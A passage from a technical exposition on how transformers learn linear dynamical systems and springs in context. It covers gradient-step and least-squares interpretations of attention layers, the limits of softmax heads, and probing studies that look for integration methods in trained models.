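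In the earlier system with states 1, 0.9 and 0.81, a guess of F₀ = 0.5 misses the two transitions by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and 0.81 − 0.45 = 0.36. The keys are 1 and 0.9 and the query is 0.81, so the attention weights are 0.81 and 0.729. With η = 0.3, the layer adds 0.3 × (0.81 × 0.4 + 0.729 × 0.36) = 0.176 to the first prediction of 0.405 and gets 0.581. A gradient step on F moves it from 0.5 to 0.717, which gives the same prediction, 0.717 × 0.81 = 0.581. The correct next state is 0.729.

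The same weights work at every position, so the layer takes a gradient step for each prefix of the sequence in parallel, without explicitly computing the updated map. If F₀ is zero, the prediction is η Σᵢ sᵢ(sᵢ₋₁ᵀsₜ), which is the closed-form least-squares prediction with the inverse matrix replaced by the constant η. One gradient step and least squares without the inverse are then the same arithmetic, so inspecting the weights cannot favour either description.

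### What training finds

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer to predict the next state of fully observed linear systems, to see whether training produces these weights. Each sequence had its own random orthogonal one-step map, which rotates or reflects the state without changing its length. Each token had the form (0, sₜ, sₜ₋₁), so it already contained the previous state.

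The trained weight products had the block pattern given in the proposition. During training, the layer's test loss converged to the loss of one gradient step, and after training the two losses matched at each context length. Averaging the trained and constructed weight products left the loss almost unchanged, which would be unlikely if the two sets of weights did the task in different ways.

Von Oswald and colleagues chose the step size and the initial guess F₀ to match the layer, and the formula then reproduced the layer's outputs. For a state of n numbers, the formula has n² + 1 adjustable values. The two weight products have 18n² entries between them, so the fitted formula still excludes most of the layer's possible behaviours.

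One gradient step is also much less accurate than the full regression. Von Oswald and colleagues designed a layer that solves the regularised least-squares problem exactly at each position, and its loss was much lower than the trained layer's. The match with one gradient step therefore shows that a single linear layer, given ready-made transitions, learns the one step its architecture allows. It does not show whether deeper networks build the transitions themselves and then take further steps.

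### Why the encoding of the tokens matters

Sander, Giryes and colleagues (2024) derived the optimal weights in *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* and found that they depend on the tokens used. Their sequences follow sₜ₊₁ = F sₜ without noise, where F preserves the length of vectors and differs from sequence to sequence. Their proofs assume that the matrices F all commute. In suitable coordinates, each of the d entries of the state is then a complex number of absolute value 1 that rotates by its own fixed angle at every step.

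With tokens of the form (0, sₜ, sₜ₋₁), and with the blocks of the weight matrices restricted to multiples of the identity, the optimal layer performs one gradient step from a guess of zero. The best step size is

η = Σ T / Σ (T² + (d − 1)T),

where both sums run over the context lengths T in training, from 2 up to the longest.

One step cannot be accurate throughout a sequence because the gradient in the formula is a sum over transitions, so it grows with the context while η stays fixed. In this setting the layer predicts ηT times the correct next state, plus some interference between coordinates. For d = 5 and contexts of up to 50 states, η is 0.0265, so the prediction is about a quarter of the right size after ten states, the right size near the 38th, and a third too large at the 50th. As the longest context T_max grows, η approaches 3/(2T_max) and the average squared error levels off at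 a quarter of the error from always predicting zero.

Tokens that hold only the present state lead to a different calculation. Sander and colleagues use several heads, a learned weight for each pair of positions, no residual connection (the usual addition of a layer's input to its output), and the second-to-last state as the query. For independent complex coordinates, the optimal layer multiplies each coordinate of the last state by the complex conjugate of the same coordinate one step earlier. The coordinates have absolute value 1, so this product equals their ratio, which is the rotation made in one step. Multiplying each coordinate of the last state by its rotation gives the next state. This calculation has no step size and needs only two states for zero error, but it requires one head per coordinate.

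If the maps are ordinary real rotations, half as many heads suffice, because the layer can use the identity

R² = 2cos(θ) R − I,

where R is a rotation by the angle θ. Applied to the state before last, it says that the next state is 2cos(θ) times the last state minus the one before. The learned position weights are 2 for the last state and −1 for the one before, and the layer gets cos(θ) from the product of the two states.

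The undamped spring with ω = 1 and Δt = 0.5 is such a rotation. Its first two states are (1, 0) and (0.878, −0.479), and their dot product is 0.878, the cosine of 0.5. Multiplying the second state by twice this dot product and subtracting the first state gives (0.540, −0.841), the exact third state. This is the recurrence given earlier for a spring's position, with the frequency inferred from the context.

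This closed form requires data with a fixed scale. The layer multiplies three states together, so doubling every state multiplies its prediction by eight. Sander and colleagues avoid this problem by starting every sequence from the same vector. A layer trained on springs released from different distances could not use the same weights without normalisation.

Training found these solutions when the maps commuted. With states of ten numbers and sequences of 15, Sander and colleagues trained ten heads on the complex case and eight on the real one, from random starting weights. In both cases the loss became arbitrarily small and the weights agreed with the theory. Training did not reach the exact optimum when they trained only the position weights and restricted the rotation angles to a narrow range near zero, which made neighbouring states nearly the same. The exact solution still used only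 the last state, but gradient descent spread the weights smoothly over recent positions.

For maps that do not commute, there are experiments but no proofs. Sander and colleagues trained linear-attention models of one to six layers on 16,384 sequences of 50 five-dimensional states, using tokens that included the previous state. They compared each model with gradient descent run for as many steps as the model had layers, at a well-chosen step size. Models with up to three layers roughly matched gradient descent, but beyond that gradient descent was more accurate by orders of magnitude. A standard transformer with softmax and feed-forward networks did better than gradient descent. When tokens held only the present state, adding heads barely helped until the researchers wrote each state into its token twice, an effect they leave unexplained.

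### Noisy observations

Vlǎdǎrean and colleagues study systems with a hidden state, process noise, and a single noisy reading y at each step. Each token contains k successive readings and the reading that followed them. The last token has a zero in place of the unknown next reading, and the training loss measures only the error in predicting that reading.

For a window of one, their theorem is the result mentioned in the previous section: the optimal linear attention layer takes one gradient step on an order-one autoregressive model. It predicts the last of T readings as

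ŷ_T = q g, where g = y_T₋₁ × the average of yᵢyᵢ₊₁ over the context.

The best q is E[g y_T]/E[g²], the ordinary regression coefficient of the next reading on g across all training systems. It is the size of the gradient step, which starts from a coefficient of zero.

The layer could also use the average of yᵢ², and the proof rules out any contribution from it by assuming that a system matrix F and its negative are equally likely. Replacing F by −F flips the sign of every second reading. This reverses the sign of products of neighbouring readings but leaves the squares unchanged, so any contribution from the squares averages to zero. The result therefore depends on the training distribution. When all systems decay without changing sign, as in the single-layer lower bound of the previous section, the symmetry is absent and the squares can help.

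Vlǎdǎrean and colleagues checked the theorem on sequences of 30 readings from systems with five hidden variables. They trained for 8,000 iterations, with at least 3,000 new systems in each, under each of four ways of drawing the system matrices and noise. For a window of one in the simplest setting, all entries of the trained matrices rounded to zero at two decimals except −1.36 and −1.34. The theorem determines the weights only up to a rescaling between the two matrices, so only the product of these two values matters, and it gives a positive step size of 1.82.

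With longer windows, the trained weights do not implement plain gradient descent. The same symmetry produces a checkerboard pattern of zeros in the trained matrices. For a window of two, the main entries of the query–key matrix were 1.91, −2.35 and −0.78, and no other entry exceeded 0.02 in size. Vlǎdǎrean and colleagues have not proved optimality here, but they interpret the pattern through preconditioned conjugate gradient. Like gradient descent, this method minimises a squared error step by step, but it rescales the gradient with a fixed matrix P, the preconditioner, and chooses each new direction so that it does not undo earlier progress.

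Let H be the average product of a window with itself and g the average product of a window with the reading that followed, so that least squares would give the coefficients H⁻¹g. Two steps of the method from zero give a combination of Pg and PHPg. For an even window length, the coefficients that the trained layer applies to the last window are a combination of

Pg, PHq and p,

where the weights fix P, q and p. The two match if q points in the same direction as Pg and the extra vector p does no harm. For a window of four, Vlǎdǎrean and colleagues estimated H and g from batches of 16,000 sequences and measured the cosine between PHq and PHPg. It was 0.88 in one setting and 0.93 in another, where 1 would mean the same direction. A further test gave −0.99, which suggests that p corrects the error left by the other terms.

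Vlǎdǎrean and colleagues call these results preliminary. In conjugate gradient, Pg is different for each sequence, but q is stored in the weights and is the same for every sequence. The cosines therefore show only that q resembles the direction for the average system, not that the layer computes a second direction from the sequence it is reading. Conjugate gradient also requires a symmetric P, but the trained P is not symmetric, so they appeal to a looser family of methods that allows for this.

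### What one softmax head cannot do

All of these layers used linear attention, whose weights can be negative. Sander and colleagues could not find a natural expression for the optimal weights with softmax, even when the state is a single number. In their experiments with commuting maps, models with softmax failed to learn the closed-form solution. Duthé and colleagues give a simple reason why softmax makes oscillations difficult.

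They consider one head that reads two successive positions of a spring, with no residual connection and no feed-forward network. Apart from an offset due to position codes, its prediction is

x̂ₜ₊₁ = w(a₁xₜ + a₂xₜ₋₁),

where the softmax makes a₁ and a₂ positive with a sum of one, and w is a learned output weight. The coefficients on the two positions are wa₁ and wa₂, so they have the same sign. The undamped spring with ω = 1 and Δt = 0.5 needs 1.755 and −1.

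Letting the softmax weights vary with the data does not remove the difficulty, because w would still have to be positive at some steps and negative at others. Released from position 1, this spring passes through 0.878 and 0.540. Any softmax average of the first two positions is positive, and so is the third position, so w must be positive. Later the spring moves from 0.540 to 0.071 and then to −0.416. The average of the two earlier positions is again positive, but the next position is negative, so w must be negative.

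If the coefficients are fixed and have the same sign, the best rule for this spring ignores the earlier position and predicts 0.878 times the present one. Its typical error is 48% of the typical displacement. Applying the rule repeatedly shrinks the position toward zero without oscillating, which is an extreme form of the oversmoothing that Duthé and colleagues observed.

A single head can reproduce a damped spring's recurrence only if the recording has fewer than four samples per period. In the notation of the oscillator equation, the exact coefficients are 2e^(−γΔt)cos(ω′Δt) on the present position and −e^(−2γΔt) on the previous one, where ω′ is the frequency, slightly lowered by friction. The second coefficient is always negative, and the first is negative only when a step covers more than a quarter of a period.

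Duthé and colleagues trained the head on one lightly damped spring at a time, with a mass of 1 kg and 25 samples a second. The table shows their two springs and the worked example. The coefficients for the softer spring come from the formula above, because Duthé and colleagues report only the signs.

| Spring | Samples per period | Coefficient on present position | Coefficient on previous position | Can one softmax head produce them? |
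|---|---|---|---|---|
| ω = 1, Δt = 0.5, no damping | 12.6 | 1.755 | −1 | No |
| Stiffness 500 N/m | 7.0 | 1.24 | −0.98 | No |
| Stiffness 2,000 N/m | 3.5 | −0.435 | −0.980 | Yes |

For the stiffer spring, a head can put weights of 0.31 and 0.69 on the two positions and multiply the weighted sum by −1.415. The trained model reproduced the motion, and the frequency response of its learned rule had a clear peak at the spring's natural frequency of 7.12 Hz. For the softer spring, the model's predictions still oscillated visibly, but the frequency response had no peak at the natural frequency of 3.56 Hz.

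Another test used two masses joined by springs. Given the displacements of both masses at three successive times, the model recovered both vibration frequencies. Given the displacement of only one mass, it failed with three times and succeeded with four, as expected for a system whose state has four numbers.

This success is consistent with the sign constraint. At the same 25 samples a second, the exact four-term rule for these masses and springs has coefficients of about −0.07, 0.00, −0.13 and −0.94. None is appreciably positive, so one softmax head can come very close to the rule.

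A second head removes the constraint on signs, because the output layer can add one average and subtract another. A two-head model that Duthé and colleagues trained on the softer spring reproduced the motion, with output weights of 1.087 and −1.244 for the two heads. The model was not applying the exact two-term rule with fixed coefficients, because that rule needs a coefficient of 1.24 on the present position, and in their formula that coefficient can be at most 1.087. The softmax weights, which change with the data, or the position codes must have made up the difference.

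A residual connection also helps because it adds a multiple of the present position directly. The head can then supply the negative coefficient on the previous position, and the residual path the rest. Standard transformer layers have both several heads and a residual connection, and Duthé and colleagues say their result should not be read as a general limit on transformers.

Even so, neither component is enough for a layer that must predict many springs from two positions each. Softmax weights sum to one, so the coefficients from the heads and the residual path add up to a number fixed by the trained weights, however many heads there are. The exact coefficients for an undamped spring add up to 2cos(ωΔt) − 1, which is 0.755 when ωΔt is 0.5 and 0.081 when it is 1. To fit both springs exactly, a layer that reads two positions needs a component that lets this sum vary with the context, such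 as a feed-forward network or linear attention. Each model in these experiments was trained on a single system, so its weights could store the frequency instead of inferring it from context.

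## Reading the layers of deeper models: least squares on past transitions

One gradient step approximates the full regression poorly when some directions of the state vary more than others. Suppose a state has two coordinates that evolve independently and whose magnitudes stay at 1 and 2. Over a long context, the sum of squares for the larger coordinate is four times that for the smaller. One gradient step from zero with step size η predicts each coordinate's correct next value multiplied by η times its sum of squares, so if η makes the prediction for one coordinate correct, the prediction for the other is off by a factor of four.

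Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, proved that training leads a linear attention layer to this solution, one gradient step, if its initial weights have a suitable diagonal pattern. They assumed noiseless sequences, one-step maps that rotate each coordinate separately, and starting states whose coordinates are independent Gaussian numbers with variance σ². For long sequences, the trained layer's prediction for a coordinate of size x is the true next value multiplied by x²/(5σ²), which is one fifth on average.

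Exact least squares avoids the problem because the inverse matrix in its formula divides each direction by its own sum of squares. Most of the evidence on whether deeper networks learn this division comes from von Oswald and colleagues (2023, revised October 2024), who trained small transformers on three families of sequences. As in their one-layer experiments, each sequence had its own random orthogonal one-step map F.

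| Family | Rule | What the model reads at each step | Input that makes the prediction linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully observed linear | sₜ₊₁ = F sₜ + noise | the whole state, 10 numbers | sₜ |
| Partially observed linear | the same, with a state of 15 numbers | 5 numbers, random mixtures of the state | several recent observations |
| Nonlinear | sₜ₊₁ = F φ(sₜ) + noise | the whole state, 10 numbers | φ(sₜ) |

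The function φ is a small random neural network shared by all sequences, so a transformer can store it in its weights. The full transformers had up to seven softmax layers with four heads each, plus feed-forward networks and layer normalisation. They read one observation per token, usually over 50 steps.

Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesise that training a network to predict the next observation also gives it a learning procedure that runs while it predicts. As the network reads a sequence, its layers fit a small linear model to the part read so far by reducing an inner objective, the squared error L(F) on past transitions, and the small model's output becomes the prediction. The fitted model exists only in the activations. Von Oswald and colleagues call this process mesa-optimization, a term from Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 work on learned optimisers for an optimisation process that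 another one, training, produces inside a network.

### The proposed circuit

A key and its value come from the same token, so to use a past transition the network needs the input sᵢ₋₁ and the target sᵢ in one token. A plain trajectory has only one state per token, so the first layer of the proposed circuit copies the previous state into each token, a step von Oswald and colleagues call token binding. Sander and colleagues proved that a softmax transformer can do this to any accuracy, though they considered it a strong assumption that earlier layers would provide such tokens.

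Stacking one-step layers does not give several steps of gradient descent. A second step at position t requires the errors that the map fitted at t makes on every past transition. But each earlier position i holds a prediction from the map fitted at i, which used only the data up to i because attention is causal. The stack therefore runs a biased procedure that von Oswald and colleagues expect to be slower than gradient descent.

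Their Proposition 2 gets around this by transforming the input to the regression before fitting anything. Let Gₜ be the sum of sᵢsᵢᵀ over all states before sₜ. The layers compute the preconditioned input

zₜ = (Gₜ + I/λ)⁻¹ sₜ,

where I/λ is the small ridge term. One further attention layer then computes Σᵢ sᵢ₊₁(sᵢᵀzₜ), which is exactly the ridge regression prediction for the next state. This last layer performs a single gradient step from zero, and one step is now enough because zₜ already contains the division.

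The layers approach zₜ by Richardson iteration, as in the construction with log T layers described earlier. The past states that each layer uses are the same for every position, so attending only to earlier positions does no harm. Von Oswald and colleagues also allow a different step size in each layer and add a momentum term, a multiple of the last change in z. This variant, Chebyshev iteration, can converge much faster. If the eigenvalues of Gₜ + I/λ lie between 1 and 4, six steps with the best single step size leave up to 4.7% of the initial error in z, while six Chebyshev steps leave at most 0.3%. The gain depends on fitting the step sizes to the range of eigenvalues, and training on many sequences of one kind could do this.

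### Token binding in the first layer

The full transformers learned to bind tokens. In models trained on fully observed linear systems, a linear probe on the first layer's output at position 50 recovered the state at position 49 almost perfectly, but its error rose quickly for earlier states. Von Oswald and colleagues also averaged the first layer's attention weights over 2,048 sequences. The weights fell on the present and previous positions and were close to zero elsewhere, regardless of the data. The derivatives of the layer's output showed that it was sensitive mainly to the present and previous states.

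In the nonlinear family, the network has to compute φ before a linear fit can work. Linear probes on the early feed-forward layers recovered φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₋₁), and the probes became more accurate during training. This fits the proposal that the network first computes the features and then binds them into pairs.

Binding is one of the better established parts of the circuit, because the attention weights determine which positions can influence a layer's output. However, finding it does not show that the network uses least squares. An induction head, the two-layer form of the similarity lookup described earlier, also starts with binding, so a network that predicts by lookup would pass these tests too.

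### Layers of linear attention

To study the later layers separately, von Oswald and colleagues trained models of up to six linear attention layers on tokens that already contained neighbouring states. The two weight products in each head have 3,200 entries, which formed blocks close to multiples of the identity after training. Replacing each block with the mean of its diagonal reduced these entries to 16 numbers per head. The compressed model had nearly the same test loss as the trained one, and so did a model whose weight products were halfway between the two.

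This compression is weaker evidence for a particular algorithm than it appears. Rotating all the states in a sequence gives another sequence that is equally likely in training, so a network with no preferred direction will have blocks of this form whatever it does with them. Such a network combines states using weights that depend only on their dot products. Iterative least squares does this, but so do many other procedures. Von Oswald and colleagues found the 16-number formula difficult to connect with Proposition 2 and used probes instead.

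They fitted separate linear probes at each layer and context length, some for the next state sₜ₊₁ and some for the preconditioned input zₜ. The target for zₜ used a six-step Chebyshev approximation instead of the exact inverse. Both kinds of probe became more accurate with depth and context length, as they also did in the full softmax transformers.

The probes for the next state show that the trained networks do not follow Proposition 2 exactly. In the construction, only the last layer uses the targets sᵢ₊₁. Before that, the activations contain the states and the approximations to zₜ, and a fixed linear probe could not predict the next state from these, because F differs between sequences. In the trained networks, however, the probes improved gradually from layer to layer. Von Oswald and colleagues conclude that the trained networks use a hybrid, in which the layers improve the prediction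 and the conditioning at the same time.

The probes for zₜ are more specific to least squares, but part of their success has a simpler explanation. The sum Gₜ grows with the context, so zₜ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t. Unless the errors are rescaled, a probe's squared error tends to fall with context length even if its relative accuracy stays the same. This shrinkage does not explain the improvement with depth at a fixed context length.

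An experiment in their appendix also works as a control. When every training sequence shared the same F, the weights could store it, so no regression was necessary. Probes for zₜ were then less accurate overall and barely improved with depth, and a single linear layer did far better than one gradient step. The architecture alone therefore does not guarantee that zₜ can be read from the activations. When each sequence instead came from a new contracting system, with eigenvalues of F between 0.3 and 0.9, the original pattern returned.

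Even a specific probe does not show whether the network uses what the probe finds. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tested the language model OLMo-2-1B on data from hidden Markov models, which are systems that jump at random between unobserved states. Linear probes fitted the model's activations well, but an intervention on the activations did not have the expected effect. Von Oswald and colleagues did not test whether overwriting zₜ changes the prediction as least squares implies.

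### Matching layers to steps

If each layer does about one step of work, a model with k layers should be about as accurate as k steps of the algorithm. Von Oswald and colleagues found this for linear attention models. In the full transformers, the error of a three-layer model fell with context length almost exactly as it did for three steps of the algorithm, and a seven-layer model also matched seven steps. For the partially observed and nonlinear families, the match held when they ran the algorithm on stacked observations and φ(sₜ), respectively.

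The algorithm's step sizes were tuned for its own accuracy, not fitted to the transformer, so the match does not come from adjusting the algorithm to reproduce the network's outputs. But the algorithm and the network were both optimised on the same kind of data, with similar amounts of attention, and could have reached similar errors by different methods.

The comparison also uses average errors rather than individual predictions, so a network and an algorithm can have equal errors and still predict differently. The expected squared error of any predictor is the lowest achievable error plus its mean squared distance from the best possible prediction. Two predictors near the optimum must therefore be near each other, but if each has an excess error of 0.04, each lies a typical distance of 0.2 from the best prediction, and the two can be up to 0.4 apart. Equal errors are least informative for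 shallow models, where both the network and the algorithm are still much less accurate than least squares.

In earlier work on ordinary regression, Akyürek and colleagues used a stricter test, comparing the transformer's predictions with those of standard algorithms on the same contexts. On noise-free problems with eight-dimensional inputs, the transformer agreed closely with ordinary least squares and much less well with the alternatives, which included single gradient steps and nearest-neighbour averages. The best-fitting algorithm changed with the network's depth and the noise in the data.

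The number of layers doesn't exactly match the number of steps either. The seven-step algorithm has six rounds of preconditioning and a final gradient step, and it starts from tokens that are already bound. A seven-layer transformer that uses its first layer for binding has only six attention layers left for these steps. So either some layers do more than one step, which several heads might allow, or the network does something else that is equally accurate.

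If the hypothesis is right, a network should also benefit from a layer that solves the regression directly. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this with the mesa-layer, their exact least-squares layer from the one-layer comparison. A two-layer network, a softmax layer followed by a mesa-layer, was the most accurate model on all three families, and softmax transformers approached its error as they got deeper. This shows that binding followed by regression suits these tasks. It is weaker evidence that ordinary transformers work this way, because any sufficiently good predictor would approach the same error.

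### Softmax layers that behave linearly

Proposition 2 assumes linear attention, but full transformers use softmax. The two are nearly equivalent when the attention scores are small. For example, scores of 0.1, 0 and −0.1 give softmax weights of 0.367, 0.332 and 0.301, which are almost exactly (1 + score)/3. Least squares requires small scores like these. Scores of 5, 0 and −5 give weights of 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005, so the layer in effect retrieves a single token, as lookup requires.

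To find out which regime the trained models used, von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer to reproduce the recorded outputs of one softmax layer from its inputs, then swapped it in and measured the change in test loss. They tested states of 4 to 60 numbers, with contexts four times as long as the state. From the second layer on, the replacement became more accurate as the state grew, and for large states it barely affected the loss. The first layer remained strongly nonlinear, as copying from one particular position requires.

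Unlike a probe, this test changes the network itself. It shows that the later layers of models with large states do not depend on the sharp selection that lookup needs. But the researchers replaced only one layer at a time, and the evidence is weaker for small states. The spring's state has two numbers, fewer than any state they tested, so the result does not establish how a transformer predicts oscillators.

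A separate comparison shows why lookup would be a bad choice for large states. The lookup prediction is

ŝₜ₊₁ = Σᵢ aᵢ sᵢ₊₁, with aᵢ proportional to exp(β sᵢ·sₜ),

and von Oswald and colleagues tuned β separately for each state size. With the ratio of context length to state size fixed at four, the error of regularised least squares depended only weakly on the size of the state, while the error of lookup increased. The reason is that close matches become rare. If past states pointed in independent random directions, the best of 16 states in four dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.8 with the present state. The best of 240 in 60 dimensions would reach only about 0.35.

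### Regression on stacked observations

A partially observed system needs a different regression, because five numbers cannot determine a state of 15. Von Oswald and colleagues show that the same circuit can work on a stack of the last k observations, Yₜ = (yₜ₋ₖ₊₁, …, yₜ). Without noise, Yₜ = O sₜ₋ₖ₊₁, where O stacks the matrices H, HF, HF² and so on up to HFᵏ⁻¹. The next stack is then O F sₜ₋ₖ₊₁. If the stack has at least as many entries as the state and O has full rank, the matrix

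Φ = O F O⁺

carries each stack to the next one, where O⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which recovers s from Os. Least squares on past stacks can therefore do for Φ what it does for F in a fully observed system.

For the undamped spring with ω = 1 and Δt = 0.5, observed only through its position, two consecutive readings are enough to predict the next one. The matrix Φ has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 1.755). The first row moves the newer reading into the older one's place, and the second is the two-term rule given earlier for a spring's position.

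When each observation has five dimensions and the state has 15, three observations would be enough to recover the state if there were no noise. Von Oswald and colleagues used five in their version of the algorithm. The trained transformers also kept about five, since probes on the first layer's output at position 50 recovered the observations at positions 46 to 49 with low error. With Gaussian noise, the most likely next observation given the last k observations is still a linear function of them, so a regression on stacked observations can approximate it.

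Regression on stacks bases each prediction on the last k readings and uses the rest of the context only to fit the coefficients. Unlike a Kalman filter, which is optimal when the system is known, it doesn't estimate the state and its covariance, and it doesn't estimate the system's matrices either. Standard methods exist for systems whose matrices are unknown, such as subspace identification, but von Oswald and colleagues found them hard to translate into transformer layers.

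The drawback of stacking is that it requires many coefficients. Predicting five numbers from a stack of 25 takes 125 coefficients, and a context of 50 observations contains only 45 complete examples for fitting them. The ridge term therefore matters much more than it does for a fully observed system.

The evidence for stacking is again that probes for the preconditioned stack improved with depth, and that seven steps of the algorithm on stacks of five had about the same error as the seven-layer transformer. Past observations were also easier to decode from models with larger activations, which have more room to store them. But the network need not store the observations in full. Von Oswald and colleagues prove that if it compresses them linearly into fewer numbers, the most likely next observation is still a linear function of those numbers. Sattar and colleagues showed, for a single system,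 that one such compression closely approximates the Kalman filter's state estimate. So activations from which past observations can be decoded could also contain an estimate of the state.

### Spurious pairs in ordinary regression

Because its first layer binds each token to the one before it, a transformer trained on linear systems should mistakenly pair unrelated tokens when it reads an ordinary regression problem. Suppose the examples are given as x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, where y = Wx and the inputs are independent. The network gets the correct pairs (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), but also the pair (y₁, x₂), which has no relation to W. With n examples, there are n − 1 such spurious pairs.

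With Gaussian inputs and an orthogonal W, the spurious pairs add nothing on average to the sum of targets times inputs, since xᵢ₊₁ is independent of yᵢ. But they double the sum of inputs times inputs, which the least-squares formula inverts. With enough examples, the estimate therefore converges to W/2, and the squared error levels off at a quarter of the error from always predicting zero.

Von Oswald and colleagues observed the corresponding behaviour in their transformers. As the number of examples grew, the error rose briefly, as other researchers have found in language models, and then fell, but it stayed higher than that of proper regression. Least squares on all consecutive pairs, correct and spurious, produced a similar curve with the same early rise. Training a single extra token to separate the examples, while leaving the network's weights unchanged, reduced the error considerably.

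This is strong behavioural evidence for the binding step, because the network makes the same unusual errors on data it never saw in training. It is less informative about the later layers, because the spurious pairs would cause errors in any procedure that treats each token as the successor of the one before it.

### Later results

Later research has supported the broad picture of in-context regression more than the particular iteration. Zheng and colleagues proved that training leads to plain gradient descent in their one-layer setting, but only under certain conditions on the data. When every sequence started from the same vector of ones, the trained weight matrices had strong diagonals but also nonzero off-diagonal entries, which Zheng and colleagues interpret as a preconditioned gradient step. Their theory does not cover deeper models. They point to research on ordinary regression in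 which several attention layers can run faster methods, such as Newton's. A match with k steps of one iteration does not rule out these faster methods.

The multi-layer experiments of Sander and colleagues are harder to reconcile with a match between layers and steps. Their linear attention models performed about as well as gradient descent with up to three layers, but orders of magnitude worse with more. The noise in von Oswald and colleagues' sequences may explain part of the difference, because it sets a lower limit on every method's error and can hide gaps that are visible in noise-free data.

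The inner objective may not always be least squares over the whole context. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) trained transformers on trajectories of 40 states in which one linear system replaced another between the 15th and 25th states. Ordinary least squares would fit a single map to both parts, but a transformer without positional encodings closely tracked a Bayesian baseline that averages over the possible times of the change. The match is only in predictions, but it shows that the training sequences affect which past transitions count and how much. Least squares with equal weight on every transition suits sequences from a single unchanging system.

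## Probing models trained on oscillators for the matrix exponential

The probes in the previous section looked for the ingredients of least squares in models that read five or ten numbers at each step. A spring's state has only two numbers and follows a differential equation, so a model trained on springs could imitate a numerical integrator instead of fitting a matrix by regression. Kantamneni and colleagues trained small transformers on springs in 2024 and probed their activations for signs of three integration methods. They concluded that the models probably use the matrix exponential for springs without friction, but their evidence was much weaker for springs with friction. The peer-reviewed version, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark's *How Do Transformers Model Physics?* (2024), reports the same scores.

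### The models and their data

The frictionless data consist of 5,000 noise-free series of 65 states. Each series has its own frequency ω, drawn uniformly between π/4 and 5π/4, and its own time step Δt, drawn uniformly between zero and one full period. The starting position and velocity each lie between −1 and 1. At each step, a model receives the position and velocity, but not ω or Δt, and predicts the next pair.

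This section uses the angle θ = ωΔt, which is how far the spring advances through its cycle in one step. The time step is sampled uniformly over a whole period, so θ is uniform between 0 and 2π at every frequency.

Kantamneni and colleagues trained 25 transformers, one for each combination of one to five layers and a width (the number of entries in each activation vector) of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Each layer had one attention head, and they left out layer normalisation to make the models easier to interpret. The models predicted more accurately as the context grew, including for frequencies outside the training range, so they learn in context.

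### Three candidate methods

The candidates are linear multistep methods, Taylor expansions and the matrix exponential. The opening section gives their formulas. Each method multiplies one or more known states by a matrix that depends on the spring, and Kantamneni and colleagues treat this matrix as the method's intermediate. For a spring without friction, the three matrices are as follows.

| Method | Intermediate | First row | Second row |
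|---|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | AΔt | (0, Δt) | (−ω²Δt, 0) |
| Taylor expansion | (AΔt)³ | (0, −ω²Δt³) | (ω⁴Δt³, 0) |
| Matrix exponential | exp(AΔt) | (cos θ, sin θ/ω) | (−ω sin θ, cos θ) |

A Taylor expansion uses several powers of AΔt. Kantamneni and colleagues probed for the cube because the first power is also the intermediate in the multistep method. Their results for the frictionless spring were similar for other powers up to the fifth.

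All three matrices depend on ω and Δt, but as Δt increases, the entries of exp(AΔt) repeat with every period, while those of AΔt and its cube keep growing. For example, sin θ is 0.588 after a tenth of a period and −0.588 after nine tenths, although Δt is nine times larger.

The context also gives a model more direct access to exp(AΔt) than to AΔt, because exp(AΔt) maps each state to the next. To obtain AΔt, a model would have to take the logarithm of that map, which for long steps means recovering an angle from its sine and cosine. It would then use the result in a formula that fails at long steps. The choice of data therefore favours the matrix exponential before any probing begins.

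The list leaves out some methods that would also work. Kantamneni and colleagues thought a transformer was unlikely to use the textbook solution in sines and cosines, because transformers predict from statistical patterns. They do not discuss the frictionless spring's two-term rule from earlier sections, sₜ₊₁ = 2cos(θ) sₜ − sₜ₋₁, which needs a single number from the context instead of a matrix.

### Trying out the probes on y = wx

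Kantamneni and colleagues developed their tests on a simpler problem. Each series has a hidden number w and consists of pairs (x, y) with y = wx, where x and w both lie between −0.75 and 0.75. The model has to predict the next y given the next x. A frictionless spring is a physical example, because its acceleration is a fixed multiple of its position. The researchers trained models of the same 25 sizes on this problem, with w as the intermediate.

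A linear probe's score, R², is the share of the variance in w that the probe explains, so 1 means it predicts w perfectly and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average.

A model might store some other function of w, however, and a linear probe can miss this completely. Suppose the activations contain w² and nothing else about w. Positive and negative values of w are equally common, so w and w² are uncorrelated and the linear probe scores 0. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore devised the Taylor probe, which looks for any function of the form

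f(w) = a₁w + a₂w² + … + aₙwⁿ

that a linear regression can read from the activations. It uses canonical correlation analysis, a standard technique that finds the combination of one set of variables most correlated with a combination of another. One set holds the powers of w and the other holds the activations. In the example, a Taylor probe with n = 2 would find f(w) = w² and score 1. Despite the name, the probe has no connection with the Taylor expansion as an integration method.

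Larger models mostly encoded w linearly, while the probes often found no encoding of it in smaller ones. Three models showed signs of a quadratic encoding, and powers above the second added little. When the probes could read w, they often found it in the output of an attention layer, perhaps because attention combines the estimates of w from earlier pairs. Kantamneni and colleagues attribute the effect of size to chance, since a larger network is more likely to contain a useful representation when training starts.

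The low scores in small models show that a transformer can be trained on this task without w becoming readable, so neither the data nor the architecture guarantees a high score.

Models that encoded w better also tended to predict better. For five models spread across the range of accuracy, Kantamneni and colleagues compared the prediction error with the probe error at each context length. In the best models, both errors fell together as the context grew. We would expect this if the models used w, but any quantity that becomes clearer with more data would show a similar pattern.

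A linear probe can also succeed by finding w in a small, irrelevant part of the activations, so the reverse probe regresses the activations on w and w². This regression often explained a large share of their variance. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that a model would have little reason to devote much of an activation vector to a quantity it did not use. This is reasonable, but the evidence is still correlational.

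### Results for the frictionless spring

For the oscillator, Kantamneni and colleagues used only linear probes, because the regression models had mostly encoded w linearly. They obtained these scores.

| Test | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding: R² of the probe from activations to the intermediate | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and model performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
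| Share of activation variance that the intermediate explains | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

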